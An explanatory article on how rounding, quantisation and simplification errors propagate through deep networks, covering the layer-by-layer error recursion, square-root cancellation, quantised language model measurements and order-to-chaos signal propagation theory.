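# Why random approximation errors do not compound in deep networks

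## What it means for errors to compound

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of similar steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list. The simplest kind of layer computes weighted sums of the activations it receives, then applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in those sums are called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 activations from each layer to the next for every word or word fragment of its text. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers.

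Approximation error is the difference between a network's exact activations and those of a rounded, noisy or simplified version. Hardware introduces it by rounding activations, and researchers introduce it when they simplify a network to understand it. Each layer can add new error, and it also transforms the error from earlier layers.

Some of this error is unavoidable. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced most of the rounding error to the step where a processor converts the result of a 32-bit calculation back to 16 bits. Engineers also round weights deliberately to save memory, which is called quantisation. They store each weight with 8, 4 or even 3 bits, and 3 bits allow only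 eight different values. Chips that compute with electrical currents instead of digits add analogue noise, which differs from one run to the next.

Other errors come from how networks represent things or how people describe networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Networks can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each feature interferes a little with the others. This interference is an error relative to an idealised network in which all these directions are at right angles. Simplified explanations also introduce error when a researcher replaces a large table of weights with a simple pattern and drops the remainder, which is usually small and looks like noise.

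### The error recursion

If a function of one number has a slope of 2 at some point, an error of 0.01 in the input becomes an error of about 0.02 in the output. A layer has thousands of inputs and outputs, so it has a slope for each input-output pair, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The table of these slopes is the layer's Jacobian, J. For Llama 3.1 8B, J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million slopes per layer, and their values depend on the input.

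Now write e(l) for the error in the activations that enter layer l. The output of the approximate layer is wrong for two reasons. Its input was already off, and the slopes turn that old error into J(l)e(l). And the approximate layer is not quite the true layer, which adds a new error d(l). Together:

e(l+1) = J(l)e(l) + d(l)

Zhu and colleagues split rounding error into old and new parts in the same way, but add a term for error inherited from earlier words of the text. *PulseQuant* (2026) applies the equation to a video generator, with processing steps in place of layers. Unrolling the equation shows that the final error is the sum of the new errors from every step, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps. An error from an early layer is therefore multiplied more times than an error from a late one.

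The equation is approximate because a slope describes a curved function only near the point where it is calculated. *WM-Quant* (2026) uses the equation for models that predict how a scene will develop, and treats it as accurate for small errors and as a heuristic for large ones.

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer computes a contribution and adds it to the activations it receives. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) writes this as x(l+1) = x(l) + c(l). The vector that every layer adds to is called the residual stream. An error in the stream therefore carries over at full size, and a layer changes it only to the extent that the layer's contribution reacts to it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the layer's Jacobian as I + K, where I leaves every vector unchanged and K holds the slopes of the contribution.

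### Gain, worst case and typical case

The gain of a layer is the factor by which it multiplies the size of a small incoming error e, which is the length of Je divided by the length of e. The gain depends on the error's direction, and the differences can be large. In one experiment in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), perturbations that rotated an activation vector grew 24.8-fold by the last layer, while perturbations of the same size that only changed the vector's length grew 7.8-fold.

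There are two ways to estimate how much an error grows. A worst-case bound holds for every possible direction of the error, however unlikely. For one layer, it is the largest gain in any direction, and for a stack of layers, multiplying the layers' largest gains gives a bound. A typical-case estimate is the growth to expect when the error's direction is unrelated to the weights. For one layer, it is the square root of the average squared gain over all directions.

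A layer's worst-case and typical gains can give very different estimates of error growth. Suppose a layer with 1,000 activations triples an error along one direction and multiplies it by 0.9 along the other 999. Its worst-case gain is 3 and its typical gain is about 0.905. Over fifty such layers, the worst-case bound allows the error to grow by a factor of 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, while the typical gain implies that it shrinks to less than 1% of its original size.

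Whether the bound or the typical-case estimate is more accurate depends on how the layers line up. If the tripling direction is the same in all fifty layers, any error with even a small component along it grows enormously, and the typical-case estimate is far too low. The estimate fails because it assumes the error's direction is unrelated to the weights, whereas the first few layers turn the error towards the tripling direction. If the tripling direction changes haphazardly from layer to layer, the estimate is good and the bound is far too high. *Later Is Better* (2026) gives the general rule that the largest gain of a whole stack cannot exceed the product of the layers' largest gains, and that the alignment between layers determines how close it comes.

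Measurements in trained language models are mixed. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. The main output directions of one layer overlapped with the main input directions of the next about as little as random directions would, which favours the typical case. But when they multiplied the Jacobians together through the whole depth of Llama, only about seven of the 4,096 directions still mattered at the end, so the direction of an error deep in the network is far from random. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) report in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that, for the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama 3.1 8B as a whole multiplies a small change by 615 in its most sensitive direction, by 31 in its fiftieth most sensitive, and by almost zero in its least sensitive.

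Errors compound when their total grows more with depth than the sum of independent errors of the same size would. The definition needs this baseline because fifty errors normally add up to more than one error, which is no cause for concern.

### Fifty layers, 1% each

Let each of 50 layers add a new error as large as 1% of the activations, let the activations keep the same size throughout, and let the gain be the same in every layer and every direction. The recursion then gives these totals after the last layer:

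| Gain per layer | All errors point the same way | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.1% |
| 1.2 | 455 times the activations | 137 times the activations |

At gain 1, later layers pass an error on unchanged. If each of 50 layers adds a 1% error and the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to 50%. Independent errors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem, and the total is 1% times the square root of 50, or about 7.1%. This is the baseline for judging whether errors compound at this depth.

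At gain 0.9 the totals level off. Each layer removes a tenth of the error it receives, and once the aligned total reaches 10%, that tenth equals the 1% that the layer adds, so the total stops growing. Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) derive the same limit in *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, which is the new error divided by one minus the gain. Even aligned errors are fairly harmless here. They exceed the yardstick at 50 layers, but the yardstick keeps rising with depth and is higher than they are past 100 layers.

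At gain 1.2, the first error alone passes through 49 further layers and grows more than 7,000-fold. After 26 of those layers it is larger than the activations. Whether the errors are aligned hardly matters at this gain, because the total is far too large either way. No real network shows an error of 455 times its activations, because the recursion stops being accurate long before that point and most networks rescale their activations to a standard size as they go. The error instead saturates at roughly 1.4 times the length of the activations, which is about how much two unrelated vectors of equal length differ. By then the approximate activations have nothing to do with the true ones.

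### How errors can stay small

The table shows two of the three ways errors can stay small. They can cancel, as in the right-hand column, or the layers can damp them, as in the top row.

Errors must be unrelated to each other to cancel. This is often a fair assumption for rounding errors. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) reports that the traditional analysis, which assumes every rounding error is as large as possible, "dramatically" overestimates the total. But the assumption can fail, as Ingolfsson and colleagues found when they quantised a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles by applying the same layers 336 times. With 8-bit numbers, the error shrank from step to step, and the network solved 84.2% of the puzzles, as many as at full precision. With 4-bit numbers on a single common scale, it solved none. The 4-bit rounding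 was biased, and every pass added that bias again in much the same direction. Averaging over several runs would have reduced random errors, but it did not help here. Giving each small block of activations its own scale raised the score to 80.1%. An ordinary network uses different weights in each layer, so its biases are less likely to point in the same direction. However, a comparison network with a seventh of the reuse still solved only 1.6% of the puzzles at 4 bits, so repetition was not the only cause of the failure.

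A Jacobian acts on an error in the same way as on a genuine difference between two inputs, so a network that damped every direction would end up giving every input the same answer. Useful damping therefore has to be limited to some directions.

The third way is active removal, or error correction, in which an operation moves a slightly wrong activation back towards its correct value. Suppose the only correct values are 0 and 1. A layer that maps everything near 1 to almost exactly 1, and everything near 0 to almost exactly 0, erases small errors and keeps the difference between 0 and 1, which carries the information. But the layer's function must be steep somewhere between 0 and 1, so the layer enlarges any error big enough to cross the middle.

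Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer's contribution partly reverses that of the previous layer, which resembles error removal. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. In some directions the reversal was complete, which corresponds to a gain of zero in the recursion, while in others the next layer reinforced the change by about half. However, the layers were reversing the ordinary output of their predecessors. The researchers did not test rounding error or random noise, so this reversal is only a candidate for error correction.

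### Some networks amplify

None of this makes non-compounding a law. It holds under conditions, and some networks do not meet them.

*TTrace* (2025), a paper on finding bugs in the training of large models, tracked rounding error through 128 transformer layers in bfloat16 and found that it stayed within a small multiple of the format's precision. Zhu and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in the same format and found that the error grew exponentially with depth. The results may differ partly because the studies used different measures of error. *TTrace* measured error relative to the activations, while Zhu and colleagues measured mean squared error, which can rise simply because the residual stream grows. This cannot explain the whole difference, because the error in the second study sometimes grew large enough to change the model's answers to medical questions.

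Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the recursion directly, in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. They quantised five Qwen3 models to 3 bits and measured the new error and the gain at each layer. (They work with squared relative errors, so a gain of 1.2 appears in their figures as 1.44.) In the middle layers, the smaller models persistently amplified error, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or damped it a little. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, kept 31% of its performance above chance, and the largest, with 14 billion, kept 88%. The larger models also introduced less error in the first place, so the gain does not account for the whole difference. The paper's recursion adds the squares of old and new error, as one would for independent errors, and it closely reproduced the observed totals. At 2 bits, every model collapsed.

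*Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019) similarly divides untrained networks into "noise amplifiers" and "noise reducers".

Even when errors stay small, it may not be possible to explain why in a few lines that another person could check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) speculated in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that in many cases no short explanation exists. Someone who wants to establish that a model almost never produces a given harmful output cannot run it on every input, and may have to reason about a simplified version instead. A guarantee about the simplified version carries over to the original model only if there is a checkable reason why the simplification's errors stay small.

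## How independent errors cancel

The total of independent, equal-sized errors grows with the square root of their number, so 50 errors of 1% give a total of 7.1%. This holds for single numbers as well as for vectors.

### The square-root law

Suppose each of n errors is +u or −u, decided by an independent coin toss. If all the errors have the same sign, their total has size nu. We can find the typical size by squaring the sum and averaging. The expanded square has n terms in which an error is multiplied by itself, and each of these equals u². The other n(n − 1) terms are products of two different errors. These are equally likely to be u² or −u², so they average zero. The average squared total is therefore nu², and its square root, u√n, is the typical size of the total. For 10,000 errors, this is about 100u, compared with 10,000u if they all had the same sign.

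The derivation also applies to real errors, which are not coin tosses, as long as each error averages zero and so does the product of any two. Totals far above u√n are very rare if, also, no error is larger than u and each averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. Under these conditions, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality puts the chance of a total above λu√n at no more than 2exp(−λ²/2). For λ = 6, that is about 3 in 100 million.

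### Random directions barely overlap

An error in a layer's activations is a vector, so how much two errors compound depends on how closely their directions align. For vectors of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 at a right angle. If we choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1. If its direction is random, all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The typical size of the overlap is therefore 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which puts the two vectors within about one degree of a right angle.

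High dimension also makes the square-root law more dependable. For single numbers the law describes an average over many trials, and any one total may be close to zero or twice the typical size. But 50 random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions have a sum of length 7.07, give or take only 0.08, because every pair is nearly perpendicular. (This holds for directions drawn at random; for a particular set of vectors, someone has to check the pairs, which can be expensive.)

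The same geometry reduces an error's effect on a language model's output. In its last step, the model scores every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation vector with a fixed vector for that token. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and found that the final activation vector turned by about 12.5°. Its angle to a token's vector changed by only 0.16° on average, or 79 times less. A turn in a random direction would have given a factor of 90, so the error was close to random. The model's first choice for the next token still changed at 8% to 13% of positions, although its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

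### Rounding inside a layer

A processor that works with 32-bit numbers rounds the result of every operation, with a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the resulting backward error of a network, which is the smallest relative change to the weights and input that would make an exact calculation give the rounded result. For a layer whose neurons each add up n terms, the worst-case limit is about nu. If each rounding error averages zero regardless of the earlier ones, the limit drops to about λu√n, which holds with a probability that depends on λ. Both limits also contain a term for the activation function that does not grow with n.

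The largest Llama 3 model passes 16,384 activations from layer to layer, so many of its sums have that many terms. For one such sum the formulas give:

| | 32-bit | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, nu | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 64 |
| Typical size, u√n | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| Limit with λ = 6 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |

In 32-bit arithmetic the typical error is 128 times smaller than the worst case. The typical figure of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to λ = 1, where the formula for the chance of failure gives more than 1, so it is not a guarantee. The limit with λ = 6 is a guarantee for a single sum, and is still 21 times smaller than the worst case. In bfloat16 neither limit is useful, because the derivation of the worst-case limit requires nu to be below 1, and even the typical error is half the size of the terms. This is one reason processors usually add in 32 bits and convert the result afterwards.

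For the error limit to hold for every sum in a network at once, λ must be larger. In the fully connected network with 897,000 weights that Beuzeville and colleagues tested, setting λ = 7 in their theorem gives limits that all hold with a probability of 99.996%. The guaranteed benefit of cancellation is modest in small layers and grows with width. For the network's layers with 500 inputs, 7√500 is about 157, or about a third of 500. At 16,384 inputs, 7√n is about eighteen times smaller than n.

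The backward error has a tighter limit when the weights are themselves independent and average zero. The limit is about 2.5u, where u is the unit roundoff, however many inputs the layer has, because the terms of the sum partly cancel as well as the rounding errors. Suppose a sum has n terms of size about 1 with random signs. After k terms the running total is only about √k, so the next addition makes a rounding error of at most about u√k. The squares of these errors add up to about u²n²/2, which makes the total error about 0.7un. Dividing by the sum of the terms' absolute sizes, which is about n, gives a backward error of about 0.7u, which doesn't depend on n. But the result of the sum is only about √n in size, so the error relative to the result is still about 0.7u√n.

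Tests by Beuzeville and colleagues support this. They ran networks in 32-bit arithmetic and used 64-bit arithmetic as the reference. In random one-layer networks with only positive weights, the √n limit (with λ = 1) matched the backward error almost exactly. When the weights averaged zero, the √n limit was too high, and the limit without n was closer to the error. They then trained two networks to about 90% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and measured the errors on ten test images throughout training. The weights of such networks stay centred on zero, and the limit without n was again much closer to the measured errors than the √n limit.

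### From one layer to many

All these limits apply only to the new error d(l) that each layer makes. Cancellation inside the sums keeps this error small, but later layers can amplify it enough to undo the benefit. The bound on the output error is the backward error multiplied by the network's condition number, which measures how sensitive the output is to small relative changes in the weights and input. The second FashionMNIST network was convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the picture. Its backward error was about a tenth of the fully connected network's, yet its output error was about the same, so its condition number must have been about ten times higher.

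*Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case limit on the rounding error of an entire transformer, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of layers. The paper also simulates low-precision arithmetic in 5,000 random transformers with 40 layers each. The average error grew almost exponentially, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so a minority of very large errors produced most of the average. These transformers had only 20 activations per word. Two random directions in 20 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.22, so errors overlap much more than they would in a real language model, which has many more dimensions.

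According to their limit, attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words, can increase the error. Attention depends on the product of two weight matrices that determine which words attend to which. When the researchers scaled this product up, the error grew roughly in proportion to the scale in a 10-layer transformer and roughly with its square in a 20-layer one. The limit was right that attention can increase the error, but it allowed much faster growth, up to the tenth power of the scale with 10 layers and the twentieth with 20.

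Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) give another exponential limit in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*. Their system, SecureCROWN, lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input check whether small changes to the input could change the network's answer, without revealing the weights or the input to each other. If every layer can multiply an error by up to ρ, where ρ is greater than 1, their limit on the rounding error grows like ρ^L over L layers. They report no exponential growth in their experiments. Their explanation is that the limit assigns the largest gain to every layer, whereas in a real network layers with a gain below 1 can offset the others.

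SecureCROWN provides only limited evidence that approximation errors do not compound with depth. It reached the same verdict as ordinary arithmetic in every test, but the relative error rose from about 4 × 10⁻⁷ in a 2-layer network to about 2 × 10⁻³ in a 10-layer one. The networks also differed in width and in the images they classified, so these figures cannot show whether the error grew exponentially with depth or more slowly. The system always rounds down, which gives all the errors a common bias, so the result is not a clean case of random errors cancelling. Weights of mixed sign can still make such errors cancel in the next layer.

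### Quantised language models, layer by layer

Quantising weights causes far larger errors than 32-bit rounding. The 4-bit format that Chen and colleagues used changes each weight matrix by about 9.5%. They ran the original and the quantised Qwen3-32B on the same text and compared the activations after each of its 64 layers. For comparison, they did the same with untrained copies whose weights were random, which quantisation also changed by about 9.5%.

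In the untrained copies, the assumption of independence held very well. The error each layer added was almost exactly perpendicular to the error from earlier layers. The cross term in the squared total never exceeded 0.16% of the square of the added error, so the squared errors added almost exactly.

Even so, the total error grew as depth to the power 0.80 rather than as the square root of depth, because the parts added at each layer, which include the layer's response to the error it inherits, became larger with depth. The activations grew roughly as the square root of depth, so independent errors of constant size would have kept the error relative to the activations roughly constant. Instead, this relative error grew as depth to the power 0.30, and by that fit it was about 3.5 times larger after the last layer than after the first. The errors therefore did compound in these random networks,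 but far more slowly than exponentially.

The trained model's final error was smaller than independent errors would have produced, and 5.5 times smaller than that of the untrained copies, because the error each layer added tended to point against the error it inherited. Over the first 48 layers, this opposition cancelled half of what the added errors would otherwise have contributed to the squared error. Chen and colleagues tested the effect in layers 17 to 48. Making each added error perpendicular to the inherited error raised the final relative error 2.9-fold, and reversing the added errors that opposed the inherited error raised it 8.4-fold.

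Independent errors cannot systematically oppose each other. Chen and colleagues traced 99.9% of the opposition to the layers' response to errors in their input, and less than 0.1% to the rounding of the layers' own weights. The opposition therefore comes from damping by the Jacobian in the recursion, not from a chance relation between new errors. This work also tests rounding errors, which Patrawala and colleagues did not. The opposition appeared in Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models, so it is not specific to one model family.

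Errors still grow with depth in trained models, and Zhou and colleagues found that the error inherited from earlier layers soon exceeds the error each layer adds. Engineers therefore try to compensate for inherited error. Quantisation software usually handles one layer at a time, searching for rounded weights that reproduce that layer's output. According to *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026), Quantization Error Propagation, a method Arai and Ichikawa published in 2025, first corrects the weights to reduce the effect of errors from earlier layers, then rounds them.

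Such compensation can increase the error. Suppose a layer inherits an error of +1 and its own rounding adds −1. These errors cancel, but a method that removes the inherited error leaves −1. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) uses this mechanism to explain why one guarantee for Quantization Error Propagation fails. Measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem is not typical of Qwen3-32B, since on average the rounding of a layer's own weights hardly opposed the inherited error. It could still occur in a particular layer or for a particular input.

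Reusing layers makes the error worse. *LoopQuant* (2026) examines 4-bit weights and activations in the Ouro language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. Under conventional quantisation methods, the error accumulated with depth and rose sharply near the start of each new pass. After the first pass, it exceeded 1.2 times the size of the activations for several layers. That is close to the saturation level of about 1.4, so little of the original signal can have remained.

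### Where cancellation fails

The square-root law fails most simply when the errors share a bias. If every error contains the same small part b, these parts add up to nb, which overtakes u√n once n exceeds (u/b)². A bias of 1% of the error size therefore becomes the larger part of the total after 10,000 errors. Ordinary rounding can produce much stronger biases. If a program adds up ones in bfloat16, the total stops growing at 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it back to 256, so every later error is exactly −1. Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing at random between the two nearest numbers, with probabilities that make the average correct. Beuzeville and colleagues point out that stochastic rounding satisfies the assumptions of their √n limit, while ordinary rounding may not.

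Errors that average zero can still be correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation r, the cross terms no longer vanish and the typical total becomes u√(n + n(n − 1)r). With 10,000 errors and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 1,000u instead of 100u. Correlations between neurons are hard to avoid, because all the neurons in a layer take the same activations as input. An error in one activation therefore affects all their outputs, in proportions set by the weights, and a neuron in the next layer may add these effects together. Later layers can also turn errors with different origins towards the same few directions, as the seven surviving directions in Llama 3.1 8B suggest.

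Outlier activations, which are many times larger than their neighbours, cause errors that are not random. In the 4-bit format that Chen and colleagues used, 16 neighbouring numbers share a scale. The largest number the format can store is 6 times the scale, and the smallest above zero is half the scale. If one activation is 60 and the other fifteen are close to 1, the scale must be 10 and the smallest number above zero is 5. All fifteen small activations then become zero, and each error is exactly the negative of the activation that was lost. Outliers among the weights do similar harm. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B kept 39% of its performance above chance when its weights were simply rounded to 3 bits. It kept 88% with SpQR, which stores outlier weights at higher precision but also differs from simple rounding in other ways.

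The size of an error depends on the input. The rounding errors in quantised weights are the same in every run, but they do more damage when an input's activations line up with them. Using the same 3-bit weights, Zhou and colleagues found stronger alignment for school mathematics problems than for ordinary text or common-sense questions. Chen and colleagues found rare positions in a text where errors no longer opposed each other enough to keep the quantised model's activations close to the original ones. They excluded these positions, about 0.28% of the total, from their error-growth averages because a few extreme values would have dominated the results. Some, but not all, of these positions led to wrong outputs. Such averages are good evidence about typical inputs but weak evidence about outputs that a model should almost never produce.

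## How randomly initialised networks amplify or damp a perturbation

Cancellation keeps each layer's new error small, but the gain of the later layers determines how large that error is at the output. Researchers have to measure this gain in a trained network, but they can calculate it in a randomly initialised one because the weights are random and independent of the error. The calculation comes from signal propagation theory, which describes how activations change from layer to layer in random networks.

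*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculates how a perturbation grows or shrinks in fully connected networks, where every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer. Each neuron adds a constant called a bias to a weighted sum of these activations to get a number h, then outputs φ(h). The function φ may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose each layer has n neurons, and all weights and biases are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero. The weights have variance σ_w²/n and the biases σ_b². Dividing by n keeps the weighted sums equally large in wide and narrow layers.

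### The length map and the correlation map

Each h adds up many independent terms, so in a wide layer the values of h follow a bell curve centred on zero. Only the width of the curve can change from layer to layer. If q is the average of h² over a layer, then

q(l) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(l−1) z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal random number and E is the average over z. This equation is the length map. It replaces thousands of separate neurons with one average, which physicists call a mean-field theory. In tanh networks, q converges to a fixed value q*, often within four layers, whatever the length of the input. An error that only makes the activation vector longer or shorter therefore dies out quickly in such a network. An error that changes the vector's direction can last much longer.

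To follow direction, Poole and colleagues ran two inputs through the same network and tracked c, the cosine of the angle between their two vectors of h. Once both vectors have the length that q* implies,

c(l) = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are normal random numbers with variance q* and correlation c(l−1). This is the correlation map. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at c = 1, which is

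χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of φ.

The same number, χ, follows from the Jacobian. Let e be a small error in the values of h in one layer. The error that reaches neuron i of the next layer is the sum of W(i,j) φ′(h(j)) e(j) over all neurons j, where W(i,j) is the weight from neuron j to neuron i. Squaring this sum and averaging over the weights removes the cross terms, as in the square-root law, and leaves σ_w²/n times the sum of φ′(h(j))² e(j)². Summing over the n neurons of the next layer cancels the factor 1/n. If the error is unrelated to the slopes φ′(h(j)), the total is χ times the squared length of e, so the length of the error is typically multiplied by √χ.

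Other papers report the Lyapunov exponent λ = ½ log χ; a small error scales as e^(λL) over L layers. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) estimates λ by running an input and a slightly perturbed copy through networks that mix tanh with Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The exponent was negative where tanh dominated and positive where Swish did, so the choice of activation function φ alone can determine whether a random network damps or amplifies errors.

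### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

When χ is below 1, small differences shrink from layer to layer, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that 1 − c then decays as e^(−l/ξ), with a depth scale of ξ = −1/log χ layers. Since 1 − c is proportional to the square of the distance between the two vectors, the distance itself takes 2ξ layers to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). A gain of 0.9 means χ = 0.81 and ξ = 4.7, so an error shrinks by that factor every 9.5 layers. At a gain of 0.99 it takes about 100 layers. But differences between inputs shrink too, so all inputs eventually converge to the same vector and the output no longer depends on the input.

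When χ is above 1, the network is chaotic. Two nearly identical inputs move apart until c reaches a second fixed value c* below 1, where the distance between them is √(2(1 − c*)) times their length. With large weights c* is close to 0, so this ratio levels off at 1.4, as in the 50-layer worked example. Greater precision only delays this growth. At a gain of 1.2, a bfloat16 rounding error of 0.4% grows to the size of the activations in about 30 layers. A 32-bit rounding error starts out 65,000 times smaller and takes about 91 layers.

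At χ = 1, the boundary between the two regimes, ξ is infinite, and a small error neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. Training passes gradients backwards through the layers to compute how each weight affects the output, and the squared size of these gradients also changes by a factor of χ per layer. Training fails if these gradients vanish or explode. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and found that training worked when the depth was not much larger than ξ. Engineers therefore have to initialise deep networks near χ = 1 to train them, which also keeps small errors stable.

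### ReLU networks with 32 layers

For ReLU, the slope φ′ is 1 for positive h and 0 for negative h, and half the values of h are positive, so χ = σ_w²/2. χ equals 1 when σ_w² = 2, which means a weight variance of 2/n. This is He initialisation, a standard starting point for ReLU networks. With zero biases, the length map becomes q(l) = q(l−1), so activations of any length keep that length on average. The typical gain is 1 in every layer, and so is the typical factor over 32 layers.

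A large n × n matrix of random numbers with variance 1/n stretches a vector to at most about twice its length. With variance 2/n, the largest stretch is about 2√2, or 2.8. ReLU cannot lengthen the difference between two vectors, so multiplying the largest stretches of all the layers gives a worst-case bound on the growth of any error. Over 32 layers, this bound is (2√2)^32 = 2^48, or about 280 trillion.

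In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017), Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli calculated the full range of stretches for the whole network at a given input. In a deep ReLU network with χ = 1, the largest squared stretch is about 2eL, where e is 2.718 and L is the number of layers. For 32 layers that is 174, so the largest stretch is about 13.

| Estimate for 32 ReLU layers with weight variance 2/n | Growth of a small error |
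|---|---|
| Product of the largest stretches of the weight matrices | 2^48, or 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Most sensitive direction of the whole network | about 13 |
| Typical direction | 1 |

The product bound is so far off because the directions that one random matrix stretches most are generally not those that the next, independent matrix stretches most. Although the typical factor is 1, a few directions grow a great deal and many shrink almost to nothing. The squared stretches average 1, but their variance is 2L, or 64 at this depth, according to Pennington and colleagues. An error in a random direction has a small component along each of these directions, so its length hardly changes.

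The factor of 13 applies at a single input, and an adversary who could also choose the input might find a more sensitive one. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest sensitivity over all pairs of inputs, for networks with a single output. With zero biases, this sensitivity grows only as the square root of the logarithm of depth, with high probability over the weights. Earlier upper bounds for deep networks of moderate width were exponential. With random biases, the new upper bound grows as the square root of depth.

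This result is of limited use for approximation errors for two reasons. The theorem with matching upper and lower bounds requires a width of at least about L⁶ times the number of inputs, up to constants and a logarithm, and L⁶ is already about a billion when L is 32. It also concerns changes to the input, which has far fewer dimensions than the layers. Rounding errors arise inside the layers and can point in any of their n directions, including sensitive ones that no change to the input would reach, so the calculation by Pennington and colleagues is the better guide for them.

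### Small errors and large differences

At χ = 1, the gain is 1 only for very small errors, and larger differences shrink. For ReLU with weight variance 2/n, two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and about 0.97 after 32. By then, the distance between them, relative to their length, has fallen by a factor of about six. A small error has kept its relative size, so it is now about six times larger compared with the difference between the two inputs.

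Labatie's normalised sensitivity measures the growth of noise relative to the variation of the activations across inputs, rather than to their length. In plain ReLU networks it increases with every layer. In his 200-layer experiments the increases shrank with depth, but only because the activations for all inputs were collapsing onto a single line. By then each neuron was either always on or always off, so the network was almost linear and nearly useless.

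Labatie also examined layers of limited width, where the average over neurons is not exact. Each layer multiplies the squared noise by a random factor close to 1. The logarithms of these factors add up, so over many layers the noise follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. He Initialisation fixes the average over all draws of the weights, but most draws fall below that average and a few lie far above it. The effect is weaker in wider layers. Budzinskiy and colleagues saw similar rare large errors in their narrow random transformers.

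### Residual connections and normalisation

Most modern networks add each layer's output to a residual stream and rescale activations to a standard size. Both steps change the product of gains, and their combined effect matters more than either effect alone.

Labatie studied batch normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's average over many inputs and divides by its standard deviation. In a random network without residual connections, batch normalisation made the normalised sensitivity grow exponentially with depth. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens directions in which the inputs differ a lot and strengthens those in which they differ little. Noise is spread over all directions, so it grows relative to the signal. ReLU multiplies the normalised sensitivity by a further factor of between 1 and √2 per layer.

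Residual connections turn this exponential growth into a power law. When the residual stream already holds the sum of l earlier contributions, the next one makes up only about 1/(l+1) of the total variance, so its effect on sensitivity shrinks in proportion. Labatie's bounds on the growth of sensitivity at step l have the form √(1 + η/(l+1)), where η depends on what happens inside the layer. If η = 1, sensitivity would grow by a factor of √2 per step without this reduction, or 65,536 over 32 steps. With it, the total growth is √17, or about 4.1. In Labatie's simulations, a residual network of 500 two-layer blocks changed about as much as the first 15 layers of a network without residual connections.

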